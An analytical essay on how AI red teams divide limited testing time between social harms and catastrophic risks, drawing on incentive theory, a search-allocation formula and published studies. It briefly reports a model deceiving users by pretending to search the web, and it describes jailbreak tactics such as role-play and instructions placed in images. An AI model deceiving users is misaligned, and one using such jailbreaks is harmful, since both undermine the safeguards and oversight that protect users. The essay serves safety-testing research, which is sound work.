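The argument weakens when one job makes the other easier. In that case d is negative, and the best bonus goes up. A tester who discovers a jailbreak while collecting slurs may be able to reuse it on weapons questions, so a reward for slurs could help both jobs. The argument also weakens when testers take professional pride in their work. The tester in the example cared only about pay, but someone who joined a red team to prevent a pandemic would probably give up less of the pathogen work.

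The simplest remedy is a fixed salary with no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that this is best when the measured work is worth nothing to the employer without the unmeasured work, even if the worker doesn't mind risk. Employers can also use rules instead of rewards, such as reserving hours for work that nobody can score. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employer who can separate the tasks does better to give the easily measured ones to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another. A red team organised this way would separate work that managers can score from work they can't, and that division need not match the one between social harms and catastrophic risks.

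### Which kind of risk is easier to measure?

Whether a broad brief pulls testers toward one kind of harm depends on what their employer counts. If it counts bad outputs, testers are drawn toward social harms. A program can score thousands of replies for slurs in an afternoon, whereas a study of uplift may take several weeks to produce one result. A manager who has to show steady progress will find that easier with tests for slurs.

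Capability thresholds can pull testers toward catastrophic risks, because a test result near a threshold can affect what the company must do before release. One such result may matter more to senior managers than 10,000 scored replies. A team that reports to those managers has good reason to work on weapons and hacking first, even though each finding costs far more.

Testers may also favor what is easy to measure within each kind of risk. Refusals of weapons questions are easier to count than uplift is to measure, and a tester can record an insult at once but may never learn whether months of conversation left a lonely user worse off. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) argues that AI red teams concentrate on flaws in individual models and overlook harms that arise from how models, users and their surroundings interact. The paper gives no figures for testers'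 hours, so it is more a critique of the field than a measurement of it. We would still expect this pattern from the multitask argument, because a flaw in one model is much easier to record than a harm that arises from those interactions.

### Word lists and launch dates

Evidence from inside workplaces is scarce. The most useful study here is *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025), which reports interviews with 17 people in China whose jobs involved red teaming or closely related work.

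Lists of sensitive words determined what some testers checked. One man worked on a social media platform's bot that commented on users' posts. Each of the four people on his team monitored a different set of words, and he said their discussions stayed within the assigned lists. An outside expert who tested a government chatbot received four to five thousand terms compiled by government agencies and by companies that monitor online opinion. He and his colleagues wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat any of the terms.

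This fits the multitask argument, since a word list is easy to score and seems to have narrowed the testers' attention. But testers were also told to use the list, and the interviews don't show how much of the narrowing came from that instruction and how much from being judged by the list. It is also unclear whether the lists favoured social harms over catastrophic ones, because the terms a government wants to keep out of a chatbot's replies may have little to do with either.

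Regulation could also set a low target. An engineer at an e-commerce company told the researchers that her firm put shareholders first and aimed to be the second least compliant in AI safety, because regulators would then be unlikely to single it out. A company with that aim has little reason to look for harms its regulator doesn't check.

Launch pressure had a different effect. Eleven interviewees described red teaming that began only after developers had built the software, and four said it sometimes came just before release. On the fifth day of one test, a boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win. Another team, testing weather software, began by generating fake disaster reports, which its leaders thought might make good promotional material. When the team then got into the back end and paused the system's sensors, the leaders were furious and ordered the team to stop.

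This kind of pressure affects any finding that would be expensive to fix. It could suppress evidence of a dangerous capability as easily as evidence of bias, so it is a reason to distrust late testing in general, but it doesn't show that a broad brief favours one kind of harm.

Some managers also rewarded novelty. One told testers to use their imagination and avoid any method already documented online, on the assumption that engineers would have fixed it. Testers could therefore skip an old attack that still worked, whatever harm it led to.

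Few of the testers interviewed drew on research with users, and the testers gave vague answers when asked whom they were protecting. One mentioned teenagers and another only the company's customers. Ren and colleagues conclude that subtler harms to vulnerable people often go unnoticed until after release.

A company developing a therapy chatbot consulted psychologists, but the psychologists' standard questionnaires often confused or annoyed people when a chatbot asked the questions. At another company, a user survey found that elderly people were unlikely to trust the technology again after it gave them false information. Testers could overlook these social harms even when catastrophic risks were not competing for their time, so relieving a team of its weapons work would not by itself make it notice them.

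The findings generalise only to a limited extent, partly because Ren and colleagues recruited through social networks and personal referrals. Most interviewees were in their twenties, more than half had under a year's experience, and five were university researchers. The government word lists also reflect Chinese rules, and a company elsewhere might not face similar ones.

None of the interviewees named weapons or misalignment as their field, and the researchers excluded people whose work did not concern harm to users. The study therefore doesn't show how a team chooses between the two kinds of risk. Late testing and impatient managers are probably common beyond this study, since Ren and colleagues cite earlier research in which AI ethics staff also struggled to get their concerns prioritized as a launch approached.

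### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

The distraction argument is more about the public, politicians and funders than about any single team. Its supporters argue that attention and money are limited, and that stories about machines destroying humanity spread further than reports of a biased hiring tool because they are more vivid. One scholar interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* observed that such scenarios are easy to talk about, which does not mean they are the greatest risk.

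Companies may have their own reasons to prefer talking about extinction. An opinion piece in Undark argued that pointing to a hypothetical threat demands far less sacrifice from them than dealing with more immediate harms. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public debates risk, quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that called for an end to talk of "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and for serious discussion of actual risks. On this view, attention to extinction leaves less for the people whom AI already harms.

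The Undark writer also thought the extreme risks were low, and saw no obvious path from the models of the time to an AI that could evade every effort to contain it. That argument is weaker now that AI agents have broken into real systems during tests. But the point about scarce attention does not depend on it, because a real danger can draw resources from other problems as easily as an imaginary one.

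Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of the argument in three survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 participants in the United States. The second, in May 2024, had 1,500 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. The third, in June 2024, had 4,800 in the United States.

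In each experiment, some participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not tone. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how serious they would be.

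The table gives the average change in ratings among people who read the existential-risk headlines. Capability ratings are on a scale of 1 to 5, and the others on a scale of 1 to 10.

| What participants rated | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | +0.28 | Not on this scale | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | +0.18 | Not on this scale | +0.12 |
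| Likelihood of immediate harm | Not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

In both experiments, the headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, but they did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. Only the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment supports the distraction argument. That fall narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. In the third experiment, participants in every group also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought the immediate harms more likely.

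*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats the result as proof that the distraction claim is false. Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. Her wording fits the data better. The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people stop caring about bias or job losses, but much weaker evidence about the effects of years of coverage or about the people who decide where research money goes.

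These survey results are weaker still as evidence about how a red team spends its time. A survey participant can rate both kinds of risk highly, but a tester has limited hours to divide between them. The first two experiments did ask people to rank the risks, which is closer to a forced choice, but the published analysis of distraction relies on the ratings.

Public concern also affects a team's schedule only indirectly. Voters would have to persuade legislators, or customers would have to persuade executives, and someone would then have to change the testers' instructions. In the interviews by Ren and colleagues, word lists, clients and bosses were more direct influences. A company could move half its testers from harassment to pathogens because of a capability threshold while the public worried about harassment as much as before, so a survey of public concern would not show the change.

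## How should a fixed testing budget be divided?

To divide 1,000 testing hours between harassment and pathogens, a manager has to estimate how likely an hour on each is to find a failure and how much loss finding it would prevent. Two short formulas combine these estimates. Depending on the conditions, the severity of the catastrophe can barely affect the best division or almost entirely determine it.

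### What a clean test proves

Suppose a model fails on a share p of tries, and each try is independent of the others. The chance of seeing no failure in n tries is (1 − p)^n, which gives:

chance of seeing at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)^n

A failure that occurs once in 100 tries has a 95% chance of appearing in 300 tries. One that occurs once in 1,000 tries has only a 26% chance of appearing in 300, and the tester needs about 3,000 tries to reach 95%.

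The same formula also gives an upper limit on the failure rate when testing finds no failures. When pn is about 3, the chance of seeing no failures falls to 5%, so a tester who sees none in n tries can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. That limit is about 1% after 300 tries and 1 in 1,000 after 3,000.

A failure rate just under 1 in 1,000 would still produce almost a million failures in a billion conversations. That volume is realistic, because people query language models billions of times a day (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*). A company might tolerate a million clumsy replies, but a single set of working weapons instructions could be too many. A team would need about three billion tries without a failure to lower the bound to one failure in a billion conversations.

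### A rule for dividing hours

Let L be the loss the team avoids by finding a failure, and let p now be the chance of finding it in any one hour. Then n hours of searching are worth L(1 − e^(−pn)), because e^(−pn) is almost the same as (1 − p)^n when p is small. The value of one more hour is about:

L × p × e^(−pn)

The last factor is the chance that the team has not found the failure yet. This chance falls as the team searches, so each hour is worth a little less than the one before. The team should spend each hour on the search where it is worth the most. If both searches get some hours, the split is right when the next hour would be worth the same in each. Search theorists, who plan hunts for things like sunken ships, have long studied such problems. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (2026) cites B. O. Koopman's work on the best distribution of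 searching effort.

An invented team has 1,000 hours to look for two failures. The social failure has an L of 10 and a 2% chance of being found in any hour. The catastrophic failure has an L of 100 and a 0.05% chance per hour. The first hour spent on the social failure is worth 0.2, and the first spent on the catastrophic failure is worth 0.05, so the team starts with the social failure. After about 69 hours, the value of another hour on the social failure has dropped to 0.05, and the team begins dividing its time between the two. It ends up spending about 92 hours on the social failure, with an 84% chance of finding it, and 908 hours on the catastrophic failure, with a 36% chance of finding it.

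If the manager decides that the catastrophe is only a fifth as bad, its L falls to 20 and only about 80 hours move from one kind of testing to the other. But the division changes completely if the team has forty separate social failures to find, each as serious and as easy to find as the original one.

| Social failures to find | L of the catastrophic failure | Hours on social failures | Hours on the catastrophic failure |
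|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 92 | 908 |
| 1 | 20 | 171 | 829 |
| 40 | 100 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 40 | 400 | 500 | 500 |
| 40 | 660 | 0 | 1,000 |

With forty social failures, the catastrophic search gets nothing until its L passes about 243, and it gets everything once L passes about 660.

The effect of doubling L depends on how quickly the social work runs out. With a single social failure, the value of another hour halves every 35 hours, so almost nothing is left to gain after a couple of hundred hours. The remaining hours go to the catastrophic search because they have no better use, and doubling L moves only 34 more hours there. With forty failures, the team must spend 35 hours on each, or about 1,390 in total, before the value of another social hour halves, and the catastrophic search takes about as long to lose half its value. Neither search runs out within the budget, so the division depends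 on which is worth more per hour at the start, and doubling L can move almost 700 hours.

Real teams probably resemble the forty-failure case more closely. Testers in the Singapore exercise on cultural bias came from nine countries, and each country had its own list of prejudices. A team can also list many pathogens, chemicals and kinds of cyberattack, though one jailbreak may expose several of them at once.

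A red team can drop some tests before dividing its hours. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), which describes the practice of Microsoft's red team, a team with a combined mandate, advises against testing a small model for attacks written in encodings it can't read. It also says a model with only rudimentary knowledge of weapons may not need a weapons test. In the formula, p is close to zero for these tests, so hours spent on them would be wasted whatever the value of L.

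### Attackers, repeated tries and disputed losses

The formula assumes that testers come across a failure at a steady rate, but attackers search on purpose, learn from what nearly worked, and can reuse a successful method. The best evidence comes from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes filters that block weapons-related questions and answers. Anthropic invited outsiders to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to a set of forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours on a prototype and found none.

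Anthropic then put a more practical version online for a week in February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. It held for five days, but on the sixth and seventh, four participants got through all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. By then 339 people had spent about 3,700 hours on it.

That result is consistent with the 3/n bound, although the two systems differed. After 3,000 hours without a success, the bound is one success per 1,000 hours, and testers found one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours on the later version. But a crowd can put in 3,700 hours in a week, and afterwards everyone who learns the method can use it. The timing also doesn't fit a steady rate. If each day had been equally likely to produce a success, the chance of all four successes falling in the last two days would have been under 1%. Anthropic announced cash prizes only on the third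 day, which may partly explain the timing.

Deliberate search also changes how L relates to p. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice once in ten million conversations, few patients will receive it, so a failure that testers can hardly find also does less damage. A jailbreak for weapons questions may do just as much damage however long it takes to find, if someone keeps looking. This is an argument for spending more hours on rare failures that an attacker would look for. It applies to organised harassment as well as weapons, but less clearly to misalignment, where there may be no attacker.

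Tries are also rarely independent. Suppose a program writes 3,000 prompts as 100 variations on each of 30 ideas, and results for variations on the same idea have a correlation of 0.1. The standard correction for grouped samples divides 3,000 by 1 + 99 × 0.1, which leaves the equivalent of about 275 independent tries, so the upper bound rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%.

A single prompt can need many tries to reveal a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful questions to five open-weight models without any jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of them harmfully with one reply per question, and 74.0% at least once with 10,000 replies per question. An automatic judge scored the replies, and even rare mistakes would add up over so many samples. But the same judge found harmful answers from Olmo-3-7B to only 17.9% of the questions, so the judge's mistakes probably don't explain most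 of the increase for Llama.

L is harder to settle than p because it depends on values as well as evidence. Two managers might agree on every probability while one sets the catastrophic L at 200 and the other at 700. With forty social failures to find, the first would give the catastrophic search no hours and the second would give it all of them. L also has to reflect doubt about whether the failure exists. If the team thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the model can help build a weapon, an L of 100 shrinks to 20. *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, an essay from the biosecurity group SecureBio, argues that wrongly ruling out a biological danger is much worse than a false alarm. That supports a high L but doesn't give a number. A manager who can't get agreement on one may prefer to reserve some hours for each kind of risk.

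The formula does not work for failures nobody has thought of, because nobody can estimate their p or L. *Exploring red teaming to identify new and emerging risks* (Hicks, Guest and colleagues, 2023) summarises a workshop for the UK government that found red teaming useful for known risks but limited for unknown or chronic ones.

Finally, finding a failure prevents loss only if somebody fixes it. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that Microsoft's red team only identifies risks, while the product teams have the resources to deal with them. They also recommend repeated rounds of testing and repair, because a fix can introduce new risks. The L in the formula should therefore be the loss multiplied by the chance of a successful fix. This means an engineering backlog can affect the division of the budget more than anything the testers find. In the forty-failure example, catastrophic testing with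 an L of 250 gets about 30 hours if engineers fix everything, but about 720 hours if they fix only half of the social failures.

### What tests have cost

Most published testing costs concern catastrophic risks, and many are prizes, which exclude staff time. Anthropic paid $55,000 to the four people who beat its filters, or about $15 per hour when spread over the time all participants spent. OpenAI (2026) raised its reward for a universal jailbreak of its biology safeguards from $25,000 to $50,000 in July 2026. By November it offered up to $172,000 for exceptional findings in ordinary computer security (Pogorelec, 2026). Rewards also depend on the difficulty of the work and what a finder could earn elsewhere, so this gap does not show that OpenAI considers stolen data worse than a pathogen.

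The research group Active Site ran a far more expensive uplift trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). The trial randomly assigned 153 novices to do eight weeks of laboratory work with either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. One of the trial's organisers described the costs in a post for METR (2026), an independent group that evaluates AI models.

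| Test | People and time | Published cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt for flaws in OLMo, DEF CON 2024 | 495 people, two days | $7,400 in rewards |
| Anthropic's public test of its filters, 2025 | 339 people, about 3,700 hours | $55,000 in prizes |
| Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark | Not given | About $0.4 million |
| Active Site's uplift trial, 2025 | 153 novices for eight weeks; four staff for over a year | $1.9 million |
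| LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark | Not given | $2.9 million |

SecureBio describes a "cost cliff" between benchmarks, which cost tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars each, and large uplift studies, which cost millions. The METR post disputes this because, by its figures, LAB-Bench cost more than Active Site's laboratory trial. SecureBio replies, in effect, that a benchmark is cheap to run again on the next model, but the METR post counters that models now beat most benchmarks within months. Both agree that nobody can run a laboratory trial for every release; four new frontier models came out during Active Site's trial.

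The rule for dividing hours fails when a search needs preparation, because it assumes that the first hour of a search is the most valuable. The first year of an uplift trial, for example, goes on designing tasks, getting ethical approval and recruiting people, and produces no findings. The team with forty social failures and a catastrophic L of 400 divided its time equally. If its catastrophic search needs 120 hours of preparation, the team should still do it and give 440 hours to each search. If preparation takes 125 hours, the team does better to drop the catastrophic search. A small increase in preparation time can therefore eliminate a whole kind of testing even though the danger is the same.

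Cheaper designs reduce this problem but answer narrower questions. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) replaced the laboratory with computer-based tasks. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds took written tests over two months, and 47 with scientific training typically did one coding task each. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) kept the laboratory but ran only a small pilot. SecureBio warns that very small laboratory experiments are hardly better than anecdotes, so money spent on an experiment below some minimum size is wasted.

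Sharing the fixed cost makes more sense than fitting it into one team's budget. The METR post suggests that companies pool contributions for trials about twice a year. Adding another model to a trial costs little once the participants are there. SecureBio would use each trial to find out which benchmark results correlate with real laboratory success, so that a red team could run those benchmarks on every new model. The METR post also argues that skilled organisers are scarcer than money, in which case a larger budget alone would not produce many more trials.

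### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

Researchers have begun to estimate p for failures too rare to appear in an ordinary test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate each prompt's chance of success, because a prompt the model usually refuses may still work occasionally. They then take the ten highest values. On a suitable scale, these values rise in a nearly straight line with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, so the researchers can extend the line to a much larger number of prompts.

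In tests that used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about misuse involving dangerous chemicals and biological substances came within a factor of ten of the true figure. An error of that size can still matter a great deal near a safety limit. The forecasts also depend on later users writing the same kinds of prompts as the testers, which a determined attacker won't do.

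Jones and colleagues then used the method to decide how an automated red team should use a fixed amount of computing. The team could generate prompts with a model that needs little computing, or 10 to 100 times fewer prompts with a better model. The forecasts were right about which model to use in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the wrong choice would have made more than a hundredfold difference, they were right 79% of the time. This is the closest experiment found so far to a test of budget division, but both models were used to look for the same harm.

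OpenAI forecasts the rates of more common failures by replaying real conversations. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took conversations with an earlier model, removed the last reply, and had the new model write a replacement. Automatic graders then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to deceiving the user about tools. Across about 1.3 million conversations, most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the rate after release. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search.

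For GPT-5.4, these forecasts were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, though they did better on failures whose rates changed noticeably. A team could therefore use the previous model's rates as a first estimate for many everyday failures and save its hours for whatever is new. The method helps much less with catastrophic risks. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. The chance is about 10% by the detection formula.

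To measure rarer failures, Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the change. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful reply, that reply counts as one-thousandth of a failure. They could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, and matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Testers need access to the model's internals, which outsiders have only for open-weight models.

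In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare behaviours using only the model's replies. They keep the prompts that produce the most extreme behaviour, generate similar ones, and repeat. If each round keeps the top tenth, three rounds reach events with a probability of about 1 in 1,000. As few as 200 evaluations were enough for some estimates, including on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. However, the behaviours they measured were excessive length and repetition, and the probabilities apply to artificial prompts, so they don't show how often real users would encounter a failure. None of these methods can yet provide a reliable estimate of p for the catastrophic search, where the rule for dividing hours most needs one.

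### Has automation eased the competition?

Automation has probably eased the competition for time to write and run attacks, while shifting some of the pressure to expert review. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that Microsoft's growing list of products and risks made fully manual testing impractical. The company built PyRIT, a free toolkit that rewrites prompts, runs attacks and scores replies. They say PyRIT let the team find serious weaknesses faster and cover more risks.

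Under the formula, if automation makes the search for forty social failures ten times faster, a catastrophic search with an L of 100 gets about 240 hours instead of none, even though its own work is no faster. If the catastrophic search also becomes ten times faster, it gets about 360 hours.

The catastrophic search may not speed up as much, because someone has to judge the results. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a language model can reliably recognise hate speech or explicit sexual content, but is less reliable on medicine, cybersecurity and CBRN, for which they used human specialists. If a program flags 2,000 replies about pathogens and a biologist needs ten minutes for each, the review takes 333 hours, a third of the hypothetical team's budget. A faster program would only increase the number of replies waiting for review.

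Automatic judges can also fail in ways specific to dangerous subjects. In Anthropic's public test, the grader was itself a version of Claude, and it refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% on one question. The effect was small, since Anthropic calculated that only 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different outcome on a second run. But Anthropic still had to review the records of two participants who had stopped one question short. Before opening the test to the public, Anthropic had run 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks against the filters and measured a success rate of 4.4%, but the universal jailbreak came from people.

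Ordinary software security shows the risk of reports that take little effort to produce. In 2026, GitHub, which hosts software code, split its reward programme into public and private schemes after a flood of AI-generated submissions, according to *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026). Engineers can often check a software bug by running the code, but it takes longer to check a claim that a chatbot has given a usable recipe for a toxin.

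## Do the two kinds of testing need the same people?

The same people can often provoke failures in both kinds of testing, but judging the results usually takes different people. Someone who can get past a chatbot's refusals on one subject can often do it on another. Recognising whether the reply is dangerous may take a virologist or a psychiatrist, depending on the subject.

| What the team tests | Skills for provoking a failure | Skills for judging it |
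|---|---|---|
| Stereotypes and hate speech | Fluency in the language and knowledge of local prejudices | Experience of the prejudice, or long familiarity with it |
| Replies to distressed users | Playing a believable person in crisis over many messages | Clinical training |
| Child sexual exploitation | Knowledge of offenders' methods, plus legal advice | Child-protection expertise |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Enough science to ask a useful series of questions | Laboratory experience and knowledge of what is already public |
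| Cyberattacks | Offensive security, the craft of breaking into systems with permission | The same craft, plus knowledge of real defences |
| Misalignment | Machine-learning engineering, to build realistic tasks and run them many times | Ability to tell a model's honest mistake from pursuit of the wrong aim |

Some red teaming on nuclear weapons also requires a security clearance, because the facts needed to check a model's answer may be secret. That rules out most outside testers, however skilled they are.

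### Attacking and judging in STAR

The best evidence that attacking and judging are separate skills comes from Google DeepMind, and it concerns only social harms. For *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), researchers there collected 8,360 conversations in January 2024 in which 225 people tried to make a proprietary chatbot break its rules. Testers tend to choose familiar or easy targets when left alone, so a program wrote new instructions for each conversation by filling in up to five blanks: the rule to break, how aggressive to be, the situation to imitate, a topic of the tester's choice and, for hate speech and stereotypes, a race, a gender or a combination of the two.

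STAR's detailed instructions succeeded in steering testers toward the intended subjects. The researchers compared samples of just under 4,000 conversations from several exercises. A cluster about gender and racial bias contained 1,013 conversations from the STAR sample and 45 from the 2023 DEF CON event. A cluster of requests for help with malicious acts contained 39 conversations from STAR and 797 from Anthropic's crowdworkers, who had an open brief. A combined team could use the same method to reserve conversations for subjects its testers would otherwise avoid. However, Weidinger and colleagues warn that specialists may find it harder to use their expertise under such detailed instructions.

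Spreading attacks evenly across groups also revealed a pattern that a looser exercise could have missed. Neither race nor gender alone significantly affected the model's failures, but the model reproduced stereotypes more readily about women of colour than about white men.

The design let the researchers compare insiders, who belonged to the group under attack, with outsiders. Insiders were no better at getting the model to break the assigned rule. They succeeded in 26% of conversations and outsiders in 29%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

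Insiders did judge the conversations differently from outsiders. They judged that the model had broken a rule on hate speech or stereotypes in 45% of cases. The paper's text gives 30% for outsiders, but its tables give 38% or 39%, which fits better with the separate rates for the two rules. On hate speech, insiders reported a violation in 50% of cases and outsiders in 41%. On stereotypes, the gap was only three percentage points and not statistically significant. Insiders more often objected to indirect references and "positive" stereotypes, whereas outsiders were more likely to cite a refusal or disclaimer when they found no violation.

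Most conversations were judged only by insiders or only by outsiders, so some of the gap may come from differences between the conversations. A higher rate of violations isn't necessarily more accurate. Weidinger and colleagues give priority to insiders partly because insiders bear the harm, which is a reason to count their judgement more, not evidence that it is more accurate. A biologist's claim that a protocol would work is easier to check independently, since a laboratory could in principle prove it wrong.

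Judges disagreed often enough that the researchers created a procedure for handling it. Two judges rated each conversation on a four-point scale and explained their ratings. If the ratings differed by two or more points, a third person read both explanations and added another rating, and the researchers kept all three. Medical professionals judged conversations about medicine, and fact-checkers judged those about public affairs. Overall agreement was 0.50, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Judges disagreed, for example, on whether a fictional story that contains a stereotype promotes it.

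Participants spent 1,614 hours attacking the model and 1,622 hours judging the results, so a manager who budgets only for attackers would leave out half the work. The procedure also needs many judges. A company that wanted two judges and an arbitrator for each of ten languages would need 30 people, before it considered gender, religion or caste. Even STAR, which tested only in English and recruited only in the United States, could not find enough participants for some groups, including non-binary people and Asian men.

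A later paper, *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, shows how insiders turn experience into attacks, but not whether they do it better than outsiders. Its 20 testers were students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, a group that often faces discrimination in hiring. One of them, a private tutor, had heard that parents wanted tutors from prestigious universities. The tutor asked the model to play a parent who interviews a graduate of a university outside Seoul and then mocks the candidate to a friend. Testers who were more sensitive to bias recorded more successful attacks. But they rated their own results, so the more sensitive ones may just have been more willing to call a reply harmful.

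### How developers recruit specialists

OpenAI first decides which risks to test, then looks for people who understand them. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) explains that the company's own staff usually set the first priorities, because they know what a new model is likely to do. Outside experts then narrow or widen the list. For GPT-4, the priorities included natural sciences, cybersecurity, and signs that the model might act autonomously or seek power. For DALL-E 3, an image generator, misleading pictures and biased depictions of people mattered more. When choosing testers, OpenAI also considers their age, gender, location and languages.

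A red team that tests many subjects may still draw its testers from only a few fields. Gillespie and colleagues note that OpenAI consulted more than 50 experts on GPT-4, but that most came from cybersecurity or "trust and safety" (enforcing an online platform's rules). They add that companies' own red-teamers may have little training in languages, history or ethics, and that their employers rarely reward such training.

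The appendix to OpenAI's paper puts both kinds of risk in one list of 16 areas, with CBRN weapons directly after bias and fairness. Answering the questions under these two headings takes different knowledge. For bias, testers ask whether the model treats people differently by race or religion, especially in decisions about jobs, education or credit. They can start by changing the name on a job application and comparing the replies. For CBRN weapons, they ask how far the model changes the speed, accuracy, cost or expertise involved in creating a threat, and to answer that they need to know what an attacker could already do.

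It is also getting harder to find testers for the second kind of question. Ahmad and colleagues expect testers to need more knowledge as models improve, because fewer people can check a more capable model's answers. OpenAI's best-qualified candidates may also have the most to gain from taking part, since early access to a model can give a researcher or a business an advantage over competitors.

Microsoft's team calls in specialists when neither its own testers nor a language model can assess a reply. The team also tests how chatbots respond to distressed users. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that testers hold long conversations in the role of someone who has lost a loved one, wants mental health advice or intends self-harm. When the paper appeared in January 2025, Microsoft was still developing guidelines for this work with help from experts in psychology, sociology and medicine. The draft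 consists of information for setting up a realistic scenario, examples of acceptable and risky replies, and the possible effects on the user, sorted by severity. Guidelines like these let a tester without clinical training do part of a clinician's job, but they are likely to work best on replies that resemble the examples.

Language is a less predictable obstacle. Microsoft safety-trained its Phi-3.5 model only in English, then tested it in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English, and found that refusals carried over surprisingly well to the other languages. Bullwinkel and colleagues leave open whether this would hold for languages with less training data. They also point out that testers may need to redefine harms for another culture, not just translate the prompts.

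Two of Microsoft's cases show how different the skills can be. In one, testers asked an image generator for scenes such as a secretary talking to a boss, without specifying anyone's gender. They ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. In the other, testers found that a video-processing application used an outdated component, and that an attacker could reach its internal systems by uploading a malicious file. A person could learn to do both, but practice at one would hardly help with the other.

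### What carries over

Threat modelling works well for both kinds of testing. Microsoft describes every test in the same terms: the system, the person using it, the method, the weakness and the impact. The person may be a scammer who hides instructions in an email or a grieving user who means no harm. OpenAI asks a short question that suits either kind of risk: "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?"

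General methods for getting past refusals are also useful in both kinds of testing. Microsoft's testers found that one model usually refused illegal requests in ordinary text but often complied when they placed the same instructions on top of an image. Role-play also suits many subjects. It was the most common tactic in the South Korean study, where it worked in 26 of 37 attempts, and Microsoft's testers use it to imitate people in distress.

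Test software works largely the same way whatever the subject. Microsoft's PyRIT can run the same attack whether the request concerns slurs or malware. Both kinds of testing can also use the same report format. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that testers record the prompt and reply, the category of harm, a risk level and the reason for choosing that level.

A generalist can fill in most of that form for a conversation about pathogens, but not the risk level, because one ordinary-looking sentence about temperature or storage may solve the problem that had stopped an attacker. Someone who overlooks that sentence will fail to report a conversation that matters, and someone who mistakes fluent nonsense for real help will send the specialist too many reports.

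Generalists could produce the conversations and specialists could judge them later, which would save specialists' time. The STAR results suggest that this would do little harm to hate speech testing, since outsiders attacked about as well as insiders. It seems riskier for weapons and hacking. A biologist who spots an error in the model's second answer can ask it to correct the error, and so learn whether the model could guide a real project. A generalist may miss the error, and a specialist who reads the transcript later can no longer ask. No study found so far has measured how much a weapons test loses in this way.

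### Are there people who know both fields?

A combined team would benefit from at least a few people who understand both kinds of risk. Two studies of published research suggest that these people are rare, though not as rare as the headline figures imply.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) analysed 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. It sorted them by keyword into AI safety, which includes robustness and loss of control, and AI ethics, which includes fairness and accountability. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same field.

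Yet 51% of those 4,564 authors used both safety and ethics keywords in their work. The calculation behind the 83.1% seems to have left these authors out or assigned each of them to one side, because the published rates for safety researchers (73.5%) and ethics researchers (68.2%) combine to give exactly 83.1% if there are only two groups. But an author with even one keyword from the other field counted as "mixed", so 51% surely overstates how many people know both fields well.

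Roytburg and Miller also warn that the connection between the fields depends on very few people. The best-connected 1% of authors account for 58% of the shortest co-author chains linking safety to ethics. But when the researchers shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%. Most of this concentration therefore comes from a few people having very many co-authors, which is common in science, rather than from the divide between the fields.

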